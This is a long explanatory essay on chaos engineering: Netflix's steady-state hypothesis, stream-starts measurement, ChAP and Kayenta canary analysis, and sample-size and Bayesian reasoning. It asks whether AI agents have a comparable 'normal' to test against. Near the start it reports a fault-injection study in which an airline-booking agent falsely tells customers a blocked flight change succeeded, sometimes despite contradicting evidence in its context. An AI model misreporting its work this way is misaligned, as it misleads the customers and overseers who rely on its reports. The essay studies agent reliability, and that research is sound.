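# The steady-state hypothesis in chaos engineering and whether AI agents have a normal to test against

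## What chaos engineering is and what counts as an AI agent

Chaos engineering tests the reliability of a large software system by deliberately causing failures in it. Engineers switch off a server, slow down a connection or make one program return errors, often while real customers are using the system, and then check whether the system as a whole still works as usual. Netflix popularized the method in the early 2010s. Researchers have since begun to try it on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. It is much less obvious what "as usual" means for an agent, so it is unclear what would show that an injected fault had made the agent go wrong.

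In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They blocked a requested flight change inside the booking system but let the booking tool report success. In one run, the agent told the customer that the flight had changed, and only then looked up the reservation, which was unchanged. In another, the agent made the same false claim when the unchanged reservation was already in its context. Across 1,191 runs with a fault, He and colleagues found 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. An experimenter could therefore count 44 failures or only 17, depending on whether a failure requires the agent to have had the evidence before it used the false information.

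### Failures that no single component explains

Chaos engineering was developed for large online services, where it is easier to say what normal is. Such a service is a distributed system, made up of many separate programs that run on many machines and call one another over a network. One tap in a phone app can set off requests to a chain of these programs. The system can fail even when every program in it works correctly, and a common example is the retry storm.

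*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a metastable failure. Clients send an average of 9.5 requests per second to a server that can handle 10. A client that has waited nine seconds for an answer sends its request again, up to three times. In a simulation, the load jumps to 20 requests per second for a little over three minutes and then returns to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue is still full, even though this load is below the server's capacity. Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one takes roughly ten seconds to reach the front. By then its client has timed out and sent a copy, and these copies keep the queue long.

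Nothing in this example is broken, since retrying is a sensible response to a lost message and the server works at its normal speed throughout. The server would clear a full queue by itself without retries, but retries can make recovery take a very long time unless an operator steps in, for instance by limiting arrivals to 8 per second. Alvaro and colleagues call this a metastable failure, an established term for a failure that continues after its trigger is gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), citing an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, reports that retries were the most common sustaining cause, present in more than half of the incidents.

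Real outages are messier, but they too can outlast their trigger. In October 2025 a hidden defect in an automated system for managing network addresses cut customers off from DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and InfoQ (2025) reported that other services that relied on the database failed as well. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database's errors lasted from 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM. The event as a whole ended at 2:20 PM. Amazon's server-rental service, EC2, stayed in trouble for about 12 hours after the database came back, by the account in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

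Testing each program separately does little against failures of this kind. In a report for the publisher O'Reilly, members of Netflix's chaos engineering team describe a retry storm in which every service behaves sensibly. They argue that each service could pass a complete set of tests without any of those tests revealing the collapse.

### From Chaos Monkey to the written Principles

Netflix took this up because it had moved its service onto rented machines in Amazon's cloud, where any single machine may fail at any time. In a blog post, Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a tool that switches off randomly chosen machines in the live system. It compared this to puncturing your own tire in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to check that the spare works, rather than finding out on the freeway at night. Netflix ran Chaos Monkey during the business day, when engineers were available to fix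 whatever broke.

Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, explained how the tool worked in ACM Queue in 2013. Once an hour, it went through the list of running services and shut down machines at random, though each service could change the odds of a shutdown or opt out. Dead machines turned out to be easy to handle, since healthy ones can take their place. A machine that still answers, but slowly or with occasional errors, is harder to detect and survive. To test for this, Netflix built Latency Monkey, which adds artificial delays to the traffic between programs.

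On a much larger scale, Chaos Kong exercises simulate the loss of an entire Amazon region, a group of data centers in one part of the world. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) explains that Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers act as if one had failed and redirect customers' requests to the others. Failure injection testing makes requests between chosen services fail without disturbing the machines, and it can limit the failures to chosen users. Of these techniques, it is the closest to what researchers now do with agents.

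There is some evidence that the drills helped. On September 20, 2015, several well-known companies lost hours of operation in an AWS outage, while Netflix was back within minutes. Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*, credits the company's failure tools for the quick recovery. That is plausible, but one outage cannot separate the effect of the drills from that of the spare capacity and backup routes Netflix had built.

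Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were using similar techniques, and the Netflix team came to see this work as one discipline. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short online document last updated in March 2019, defines chaos engineering as experimenting on a system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production, meaning live use by real customers.

### The four steps of a chaos experiment

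The *Principles of Chaos Engineering* sets out an experiment in four steps:

1. Define the steady state: the pattern over time of a measurable output that indicates the system is working normally.
2. State the steady-state hypothesis, which is the prediction that this pattern will hold despite a given fault. It should hold in the group that receives the fault as well as in the group that does not.
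3. Inject the fault. This means deliberately causing an error, delay or outage at a chosen point, modeled on something that happens in real life, such as a server crash or a severed connection.
4. Look for a difference in steady state between the two groups, and in this way try to disprove the hypothesis.

The group that receives no fault is the control group. Without one, engineers could not tell whether a dip in the output came from the fault or from, say, a public holiday.

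Basiri and colleagues illustrate the steps with Netflix's bookmark service, which stores the point at which a viewer stopped watching. Engineers divide a small percentage of users into two groups and make every request to the bookmark service fail for one of them, keeping the other as a control. The output is the number of people who start a video each second, and the hypothesis is that it will be about equal in both groups. If it is, engineers gain some confidence in the system, but if the group without bookmarks starts noticeably fewer videos, they have found a weakness that they can repair before a real failure exposes it.

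The measure is deliberately coarse. The hypothesis can hold even if viewers without bookmarks have to restart their film. Chaos engineers prefer to measure an output at the edge of the system, where customers use it, rather than internal readings such as processor load. A surge in traffic also counts as a "fault" if it could disturb the steady state.

Practitioners disagree about whether a chaos experiment can teach engineers anything new or only confirms what they expected. Either way, the order of the steps matters. In the O'Reilly report, the Netflix team treats a known steady state as a precondition for any meaningful hypothesis, which is a modest requirement for a video service with millions of subscribers.

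### What an AI agent is

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out actions toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't meet this definition because it changes nothing outside the conversation.

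*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The loop begins with an event, such as a message from a user. The program around the model gathers the recent conversation and any relevant entries from long-term memory, adds a description of the available tools, and passes this text to the model. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the program reaches a stopping condition and returns the answer. The airline agent might go through the loop several times for one customer, once to find the reservation, once to change it and perhaps once more to check that the change went through.

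The model retains nothing between calls. Apart from what it learned in training, it has only the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount at one time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent working for several days accumulates more observations and tool results than any fixed window can hold. Designers therefore add memory in the form of notes, files or records that the agent can use later. These contents reach the model in different ways. In the software-development agents that *Memorix* (2026) describes, the program loads files of standing instructions in full before the loop starts, whereas ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them.

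An agent also has an environment, which is everything its tools can reach, such as a booking database, a code repository or a queue of support tickets. Together, the model, tools, memory and environment resemble a small distributed system, and faults can enter wherever the parts meet. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. For example, it can delay a model's response or return a tool-not-found error. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) treats reliability as a property of the complete execution rather than of the model or its final answer alone, much as Netflix's engineers came to treat hundreds of programs as a single system.

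The use of chaos engineering to test AI agents is recent. *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering principles in evaluating language-model agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) notes that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for tool use measure success on the assumption that tools respond correctly and on time. It tests agents with faults modelled on incidents in 1,774 code repositories, and these faults can be permanent, temporary or intermittent.

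### Many short runs and one long run

A run is one execution of an agent from a given starting state. When the task is short, an experimenter can restore that state and rerun the agent, with and without the fault, as often as the budget allows.

Suppose an agent updates a support ticket and the confirmation gets lost. Trying again may apply the update twice, but assuming success may hide a failed update. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, including 4,000 controls without a fault on each platform. In 200 comparisons involving a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler versions duplicated the action 117 times. The full version, which keeps a durable log and checks the target system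 after a crash, never did. With that check disabled, the software still made no duplicates, but it could not establish whether the update had happened in any of the 100 known cases of a crash after the update.

Xu could count these failures because the correct result was known beforehand. Each request should produce one update, and a separate record at the target shows how many arrived. This much control meant running the trials without a model. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, tests the software around the model and does not show how a model would react to the lost confirmation.

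A long-running agent works for days or weeks, carrying forward its memory and the effects of its past actions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase over a week of sessions. Without memory, it has to relearn the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Memory lets it avoid approaches that have already failed and gradually develop rules of thumb for the project. Its behavior therefore changes from week to week, which is the purpose of giving it memory. The codebase also changes, partly through the assistant's own edits.

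The two cases differ in whether earlier work affects later work, not in how long the agent has been in service. A customer-service agent may be on duty for months, but if it starts every conversation fresh, an experimenter can treat its work as thousands of short runs and look for a regular pattern in the results. The debugging assistant's work can't be divided this way, because its state at the start of Thursday depends on what it did on Wednesday. The effects of its stored memory are also hard to hold constant. *Memorix* examined 19 stored histories linked to 48 tasks and found that memory selection was unstable. The relevant history sometimes reached the agent only after extra rounds of searching, and sometimes never reached it.

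Long-running agents also tend to work in open settings, where nobody has listed the tasks in advance or defined what counts as finished. Suppose a tool fails on Wednesday and the assistant drops one bug to work on another. That may be a sensible adjustment or the start of a wasted week, and there is no record like the airline reservation to check it against.

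## How steady state is measured and how a fault is judged against it

Netflix has a much simpler record to check, the number of times viewers press play and get a video. Its engineers measure this as stream starts per second, or SPS.

Netflix's *SPS* (2015), a post on the company's engineering blog, explains how Netflix chose playback starts as its measure. Around 2008, staff tracked hundreds of readings by hand to spot trouble. That was manageable with tens of servers and thousands of devices, but Netflix was heading for thousands of servers and millions of devices. The engineers looked for one number closely tied to customers' ability to watch something. Playback starts followed a predictable pattern on ordinary days and moved sharply when a device, a server or the user interface had a problem. A measure of steady state needs both properties, so that a fault changes it and the change can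 be told apart from ordinary variation.

### Why Netflix counts video starts rather than processor load

Processor load is easier to collect, since many monitoring tools record it from the start. But it can rise without any viewer noticing, and it can fall, suggesting spare capacity, while the service is collapsing. The O'Reilly report describes a retry storm in which load falls this way. A phone regains its connection and sends several hundred requests at once to the same server. The server switches to answering from its cache, a store of earlier results, which takes so little work that its processor load drops. Average load then falls below the level at which the scaling software removes a server, so the software shuts this one down. Its users move to other servers, where the same thing happens.

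Netflix had alternatives to SPS among the measures taken at the edge of the system. A shop can follow its sales minute by minute, but Netflix charges by the month, so its revenue hardly changes when the service breaks for an hour. In their O'Reilly report, Netflix engineers judged the rate of new signups too weak a guide on its own. Calls to customer service track dissatisfaction well, but the engineers wanted something faster and more detailed. They advise weighing how closely a measure follows what it is meant to track, how much engineering it takes to collect, and how soon it responds. A company that has no such measure can use throughput, the error rate, or the response time that 99% of requests stay under.

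*Chaos Engineering*, by Basiri and colleagues, reports that Netflix still monitors internal metrics during an experiment, because a service can have problems before viewers notice. Engineers may end the experiment early based on those metrics alone. The hypothesis, though, is about SPS. A drop in SPS also alerts the engineer on duty, while a jump in processor load may or may not matter.

### Last week's curve as the model of normal

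The normal value of SPS changes through the day. In each region, it peaks in the evening and is lowest in the early morning, and on public holidays people watch more during the day. Suppose a region has 1,000 starts per second at eight in the evening and 200 at four in the morning. An alarm set to go off below 150 would stay off on a healthy night, but it would also stay off if four fifths of the evening's viewers could not start a video.

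Netflix's engineers therefore plot last week's SPS line on top of the current one, so they can compare Tuesday evening with the previous Tuesday evening. The O'Reilly report likens this to reading an electrocardiogram, where a doctor checks whether the whole trace has a healthy shape rather than whether the voltage is above some limit.

Netflix used double exponential smoothing for automatic alerts. This method keeps a running estimate of a signal's current level and direction, gives recent observations the most weight, and uses the estimate to set an acceptable range. In one example, SPS dropped shortly after 18:00 and crossed the lower bound, triggering an alert as the engineers intended. When SPS recovered abruptly at about 20:00, the estimate lagged behind and briefly produced false alarms, even though SPS is a very regular signal and had returned to normal.

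This approach assumes, as Basiri and colleagues state openly, that complex systems behave regularly enough for engineers to predict them. Their main example is a graph of SPS, whose vertical axis is unlabeled because the figures are proprietary. The example is convincing for SPS, but the regularity probably comes more from the audience than from the software. Millions of people decide separately when to watch, so their individual variations largely cancel out. If events are independent, a count of N typically varies by about the square root of N. A count of 10,000 starts per minute would vary by chance by about 100, or 1%, while a count of 100 would vary by about 10, or 10%. A system with few users can be just as complex as Netflix's and much less regular, so engineers have to check the assumption for each measure they use.

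### The bookmarks experiment on ChAP

Comparing SPS with last week's curve reveals large failures well, but chaos engineers try to keep the damage small. If a fault reaches 1% of users and half of them can no longer start a video, total SPS falls by only 0.5%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary weekly variation. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, describes this difficulty from the time when engineers could make calls fail for, say, 10% of customer traffic. They had to inject enough failures to reveal a weakness without causing customers needless trouble. Engineers solved this by keeping each user and server in the same group for the whole experiment, which let them compare two groups at the same moment rather than search for a dip in the total.

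Netflix built software called the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP, to do this. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) also uses the bookmarks service as an illustration, without reporting a result. The engineer chooses a failure, in this case calls to the bookmarks service returning errors, and a service to observe, in this case the one making those calls. The calling service in the example runs on 180 servers.

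ChAP first creates two small copies of the calling service, with the same settings as the original. Each copy is about 1% of the original's size, or two servers. One copy, called the baseline, will serve the control group, and the other, called the canary, will serve the group that receives the fault. The names come from the practice of trying new software on a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone.

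The control group runs on freshly started servers, although leaving it on the original 180 would be simpler. Two new servers may well behave differently from a large cluster that has been running for days, and engineers could mistake that difference for an effect of the fault. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes the same arrangement for software releases, where the comparison is a newly deployed copy of the production version.

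ChAP then picks 1% of active users at random for the control group and another 1% for the fault group. The program that receives all requests from Netflix devices adds a routing rule to these users' requests so that they go to the right pair of servers. Requests from the fault group also carry an instruction that makes any call to the bookmarks service return an error. The bookmarks service keeps running normally, and the other 98% of users continue to use it.

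Netflix's main monitoring system is too slow to protect viewers during the experiment, because its most recent reliable data are usually about five minutes old. ChAP therefore starts a second, faster process that counts successful and failed video starts and downloads in both groups and sends the totals once a second. If the fault group does much worse than the control group, ChAP ends the experiment. According to Hochstein, an automatic stop takes less than five minutes. This check is cruder than the final analysis because it is meant to limit harm. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 AM and 5 PM, and together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. None may run while Netflix is redirecting traffic away from a region that is having problems, because the number of requests would no longer match the expected number.

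At the end, ChAP removes the fault, takes down the extra servers and passes the measurements on for statistical analysis. It compares SPS as counted by the servers and by the viewers' devices, along with failed starts. It also compares the two pairs of servers on request rate, response time, errors and processor load.

*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of ChAP, in which an engineer judged the result. Its example is a test of the service that arranges rows of titles on the home screen. For 30 minutes, ChAP sends 0.15% of requests to each group, and the engineer compares the graphs. She checks SPS, but she also expects to see many successful fallbacks in the fault group. A fallback is a default response that a program gives when a call fails, such as a list of popular films in place of a personal one. She looks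 for fallbacks because a steady SPS might mean only that the fault never reached anyone.

### What Kayenta counts as a difference

Kayenta, an open-source program from Google and Netflix, now does the final comparison for ChAP. It is part of Spinnaker, which Netflix uses to release new versions of its services. By default, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, Kayenta compares the two groups' readings for each metric using the Mann-Whitney U test. The test ranks all the readings together and checks whether one group's readings tend to be higher. It doesn't require the readings to follow a bell curve.

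Kayenta flags a metric only if the difference between the groups is clearly larger than noise. It calculates a 98% confidence interval for the difference, and the whole interval must be farther from zero than a quarter of the estimated difference. If the canary seems to be 40 milliseconds slower, the entire interval has to lie above 10 milliseconds. Engineers can also require a minimum change. The overall score is a weighted percentage of metrics that pass, but it drops to zero if a metric that engineers marked as critical changes enough.

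A pass under these rules means that Kayenta found no clear difference, and noisy data make a pass more likely. In one of Spinnaker's examples, a canary responds 23% more slowly than the baseline and passes, although the engineers had allowed only 20%, because the readings vary so much that the confidence interval is wide. This may be a tolerable risk for a release, but it is a bigger problem for a chaos experiment, because the steady-state hypothesis predicts no change, and noisy measurements can make that prediction appear correct even when the fault has affected the system.

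The choice of summary statistic can also hide a change. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives the example of play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. Two versions of the software can have the same average delay even though one makes a few viewers wait far longer. Netflix's engineers regard those long waits as a serious fault even if they are rare. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. They consider a new version no worse than the old one if, at every waiting time, at least as large a share of its videos has started.

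### The thread-pool weakness

Another ChAP experiment slowed a service down instead of making it fail, and exposed a weakness in how a program waited for responses. Many Netflix services make calls through a library that limits how many can be in progress at once. Each call occupies a thread, which can do nothing else until the response arrives or the call times out, and by default each type of call has a pool of ten threads. Basiri and colleagues added about 900 milliseconds to one type of call. Soon every thread in its pool was waiting, so the program rejected new calls and served the fallback. After enough rejections, it served the fallback for a while without attempting the call.

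For example, if a call takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second, but adding 900 milliseconds to each call cuts that to about ten. The time limit in this case was far above the response time that 99% of calls normally stayed under, so threads kept waiting long after a healthy call would have finished. The engineers lowered the limit to remedy this.

The evidence was a rise in rejected calls in the fault group, an internal measurement rather than SPS. It also mattered that ChAP sends the whole fault group to dedicated servers. The O'Reilly report distinguishes diffuse experiments, which spread the affected requests over all servers, from concentrated ones, which send them to a few. A diffuse experiment tests whether a single failed request gets a sensible fallback, but with only one slow call in a hundred on each server, most threads would have stayed free and the pool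 might never have filled.

This experiment came from Monocle, a companion program that designs experiments automatically. Monocle collects each service's time limits, retry settings, fallbacks and thread-pool sizes, along with response times from the past two weeks. For each call that one service makes to another, it can propose three experiments: the call fails, it slows to just under its time limit, or it slows to just over. Monocle ranks the proposals by a score that rises with the share of incoming requests that trigger the call and with the number of retries. It gives far more weight to calls with fallback logic than to calls without it, because the engineers want to know first whether the fallbacks work. Monocle leaves out experiments it rates as unsafe, for instance because a fallback is missing.

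Engineers found some problems before running any experiment. With all the settings in one table, they could see cases where a program would give up after 1,000 milliseconds on a call that was allowed up to 4,000. When an automatic experiment suggested a weakness, a team member still had to work through the data to confirm that it was real. Basiri and colleagues call this work slow and tedious, but they thought it necessary because service teams would stop trusting the results after too many false alarms.

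### Control groups and fixed thresholds

Some chaos experiments judge a fault against fixed thresholds instead of a control group. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a system developed at the Japanese company NTT that uses such thresholds. It uses language models to run chaos experiments on software managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program for running services across many machines. For each steady state, a model picks a measurable output, writes a script to read its current value, and sets a threshold based on that value. The script then becomes a test that passes or fails. One example checks once a second that the expected number of copies of a service is running. Another sends requests from ten simulated users for ten seconds and requires 95% of the requests to finish within 500 milliseconds. ChaosEater runs the tests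 before and after the fault, and can also run them during it. The hypothesis holds if all of them pass.

Kikuta and colleagues ran ChaosEater five times on each of two systems: a single web server deliberately configured not to restart after a crash, and a sample online shop with only one copy of its front end. It fixed the web server every time, at $0.21 per experiment, and the shop four times, at $0.84 per experiment. A threshold easily catches these weaknesses, because a server that crashes and stays down fails any check that it is running.

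ChaosEater's thresholds also had the advantage of a controlled load, because for security reasons it can work only in development environments, which have no real customers. On a live service, a threshold that is right at four in the morning may be wrong at eight in the evening. Basing the threshold on the current value also means that if the system is already slow when the model measures it, that slowness becomes part of the definition of normal.

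Comparing the system with its own recent past avoids some of this. In *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018) monitor a program first without a fault and then with one. The baseline is up to date, and there is no need to estimate a sensible limit with a model. But anything else that changes between the two periods, such as the start of the evening rush, also affects the comparison.

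A simultaneous control group accounts for the evening rush, which affects both groups equally, but the result is only relative. Google's *canary analysis* says that its release-testing service looks for a canary that is meaningfully worse than the control and doesn't try to establish absolute health. If an unrelated outage stops half the viewers in both groups from watching, the groups still match and the experiment passes. The comparison also fails if the fault spreads to the control group. For example, if the fault group's retries overload a database that both groups use, the control group performs worse too, and the measured difference shrinks when the damage is greatest. The O'Reilly report warns that large experiments can affect users outside the fault group through shared resources.

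Netflix therefore uses more than one kind of comparison. The weekly curve shows whether the service is healthy before the experiment, the control group isolates the effect of the fault, and the experiment ends if harm exceeds a fixed limit.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Whether two groups can reveal a difference depends mostly on how many events they contain. For a measure with two outcomes, such as a video start that succeeds or fails, the standard approximation for the number of attempts needed in each group is:

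n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the fault, and p₂ is the lower rate that engineers want to be able to detect. The value z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. It is 1.96 for the usual 5% level when testing for a difference in either direction. The value z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ if it occurs. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

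Suppose engineers want to detect a fall in a service's success rate from its normal 99.5% to 99.0%. The first factor is about 7.85, the sum in square brackets is 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 4,670 attempts. A group of that size would have, on average, about 23 failures without the fault and 47 with it.

A large service with 1,000 attempts per second and 1% of users in each group collects this many attempts in just under eight minutes. A service with 1,000 attempts per day would need more than 15 months at the same percentages. Even if it exposed half of its users to the fault and used the other half as the control, it would need over nine days.

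The size of the fall matters more than the traffic, because the formula squares the difference. Detecting a fall from 99.5% to 95% takes about 200 attempts per group, while detecting a fall from 99.5% to 99.4% takes about 86,000 per group.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. When one television fails to start a video and retries 30 times, the 30 failures are only one piece of evidence. The formula also assumes that engineers look at the result once, after the planned number of attempts. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers instead ran Kayenta's tests repeatedly during an experiment, hoping to catch problems early, and each extra look was another chance for a false alarm.

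Lindon and colleagues propose sequential tests, which keep the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone looks, so engineers don't have to wait while viewers may be suffering. To end an experiment in which nothing seems wrong, engineers specify in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, and the test stops once it can rule out anything larger with the chosen confidence. A pass therefore has a definite meaning, unlike Kayenta's "no clear difference". They developed the method for software releases, but it compares two groups in the same way as ChAP.

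Traffic that changes during the experiment further complicates the test. Lindon and Malek extended sequential testing to counts whose underlying rates vary over time, such as signups or software errors. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*, by Lindon and Kallus, does the same for events that arrive at any moment, such as crashes and calls to customer support.

### What Netflix's measures missed

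Even at Netflix's scale, some failures are too small to show up in SPS. Basiri and colleagues give the example of a fault that affects only one brand of television. If few customers own it, total SPS barely changes even when none of them can watch anything. In the service described above, a device that accounts for 0.1% of attempts and fails every time would lower the success rate from 99.5% to about 99.4%, so the experiment would need some 86,000 attempts per group rather than 4,670. Netflix could have put a larger share of these televisions into its experiments, but the team was reluctant to expose their owners to more faults than other customers faced.

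Errors are rare, so counting them instead of successes lets even a small group of devices change the result noticeably. Basiri and colleagues found that a single faulty device that keeps failing can raise the count just as much. In the example with 4,670 attempts, engineers are looking for about 23 extra failures, which one television stuck in a loop could produce by itself. If that television is randomly assigned to the fault group, the experiment appears to have found a weakness, and if it is assigned to the control group, it can hide one. The team had to raise the error thresholds for the automatic stop substantially, so the stop now reacts only to larger problems.

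An injected fault may also be too unlike the real failure. ChAP could inject only one type of error at each point. In one experiment, it made a service appear to return an error, and the rest of the system coped well. In a real incident at Netflix, the same service was unavailable because none of its servers were listed in the directory that other programs use to find them. The experiment had not tested that kind of failure.

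### The conditions the method needs

Netflix's stream starts per second (SPS) is an unusually convenient measure, and the O'Reilly report gives a news website as an example of a business without an equivalent. The site's traffic jumps whenever something important happens. Staff can prepare for an election or a sports final, but they can't predict an earthquake. Last week's traffic is then a poor guide to today's, and the report acknowledges that this makes the steady state more complex to describe.

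A control group would help, since a burst of readers reaches both groups, but the staff would still need a regular pattern to judge whether the site was healthy before they injected the fault. They also need a rough idea of the traffic to decide how long to run the experiment, and a sudden surge may overload the small groups of servers for reasons unrelated to the fault. The news site needs a measure that stays regular when traffic doesn't, perhaps the share of page requests that succeed.

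The Netflix experiments depend on five conditions, which a video service meets comfortably and a long-running AI agent may not:

1. An agreed output. Engineers have to settle what counts as working, and how far the measure may move, before they inject the fault. The O'Reilly report suggests a limit as concrete as stopping when 5% of requests fail to return a response to customers' devices.
2. Many roughly independent events. Thousands of attempts by different people can reveal a fall of half a percentage point. Thousands of retries by one device can't.
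3. A predictable pattern. The output may rise and fall, as SPS does every day, but engineers must be able to tell an ordinary change from a worrying one.
4. A comparable control group. The two groups should differ only in the fault, which requires random assignment, equivalent servers and as little shared machinery as possible through which the fault could spread.
5. A fault that engineers can repeat. Everyone in the fault group has to experience the same disturbance, and the team has to be able to inject it again later. Basiri and colleagues point out in *Chaos Engineering* that Netflix changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day, so confidence in an old result fades unless they rerun the experiment.

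## Whether chaos experiments confirm or explore

When an experiment meets these five conditions, engineers have chosen the fault and the measure before it starts, and they expect the measure to hold steady. This makes a chaos experiment look like a confirmatory test, in which the experimenter fixes the prediction and the measure before seeing the data. In an exploratory test, the experimenter makes no fixed prediction and looks at what happens. Yet the engineers who invented the method describe it as exploration.

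### A prediction of no change

In their O'Reilly report, the Netflix engineers tell readers to inject only events they expect the system to handle. They say an engineer who is certain that a fault will cause a serious problem should repair the weakness first, because the experiment would be pointless. With the same caution, they would like software to identify events that shouldn't break the service and never have, and then to keep checking that those events still don't break it.

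They also warn against experimenting just to "see what happens", for example by sending a system more and more traffic. Without a hypothesis, it is hard to know what to look for in the data. In *The Future of Chaos Engineering*, Hirschorn (2019) describes how, when she was vice president of engineering at the publisher Condé Nast, a dashboard grew from about eight graphs to 60 and she no longer knew where to look. Suppose each graph has a 5% chance of looking unusual when nothing is wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one looks unusual is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, with eight graphs, and 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, with 60. An engineer who injected a fault and then searched all 60 graphs would nearly always find one that looked unusual, even if the fault had no effect.

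Other practitioners mostly agree with Netflix. Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, reviewed 50 online sources, mainly blog posts and vendors' pages. They concluded that a team should fix and agree on its hypotheses about the steady state beforehand. They argue that hypotheses that keep changing are a sign of an unstable system, a reason unrelated to false alarms. By their classification, 47 of the 50 sources discuss forming a hypothesis, but only 20 discuss checking it after the experiment.

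This is evidence of what practitioners recommend, but not that the advice works. Vendors published 32 of the 50 sources. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering* is itself one of the 50, so some of the agreement probably comes from other writers repeating Netflix. The sources also differ on what a hypothesis should predict. Fossati and colleagues describe a hypothesis as typically answering the question "What can go wrong?", which is more open than Netflix's prediction that nothing will.

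### Why Netflix's engineers call it exploration

Casey Rosenthal, who built Netflix's chaos engineering team in 2015, insists that testing differs from experimentation, and he and his colleagues explain the difference in the O'Reilly report. A test asserts that a known property holds, for example that a program will produce a certain output under given conditions. The answer is yes or no, and whoever wrote the test already knew which property mattered. An experiment produces new knowledge and often suggests what to try next. On this view, fault injection by itself is only a way of testing one condition.

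The argument for this view is that people can know little about a large system in advance. Electrical engineers can derive a mathematical function that predicts how a circuit will respond to any input, but nobody has such a function for Netflix. Basiri and colleagues say written specifications can't take its place because engineers can't list every input that a distributed system will receive.

Basiri and colleagues describe two failures that arise from interactions between programs, based on ones they observed at Netflix. In one, a server slows down, and a program that depends on it puts its requests in a queue with no size limit. The queue grows until the program runs out of memory and fails. In the other, a cache stores a temporary error and then returns it to everyone who makes the same request.

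An engineer could write a test for either problem, but only if she thought of it first. In a chaos experiment, she could slow the server down and predict only that viewers will keep starting videos. If the queue then fills up and the program fails, she learns about a weakness she had never considered. The best argument for calling the method exploratory is that such a broad prediction depends on many assumptions, including some nobody has written down, and can fail if any one of them is wrong.

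### What Popper's philosophy supports

Rosenthal says the template for these experiments borrows heavily from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A hundred successful switches to another Amazon region don't prove that the next one will work, but one failure disproves the claim that they always work. Chaos engineers likewise try to disprove the steady-state hypothesis. In Rosenthal's account, confidence grows as long as the hypothesis survives. When it fails, engineers have to find out why, and they may learn something about their system that nobody knew.

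Popper's philosophy supports only part of this account. He gave a theory credit for surviving a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Engineers can expect their system to survive and still test it severely, as long as the experiment would expose a weakness if there were one. But Popper denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable. He also thought there was no logical method for coming up with new ideas. So his philosophy explains how engineers can learn that a belief is false, but it doesn't help them decide which beliefs to doubt.

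Probability theory gives better support for the idea that confidence grows. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a service can withstand a certain fault. Their experiment has an 80% chance of revealing a weakness if there is one, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there isn't. If the experiment passes, Bayes's rule gives the new probability that the service is sound:

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.98

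If the output moves instead, the probability of a weakness rises from 10% to 64%. This unexpected result changes the engineers' view of the service more than the expected one, which adds only a little confidence. They still have to investigate, because there is a 36% chance of a false alarm. How much confidence a pass adds depends on how sensitive the measure is. If the experiment had only a 20% chance of revealing a weakness, a pass would raise the engineers' confidence from 90% to just 91%.

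### Known faults and unknown unknowns

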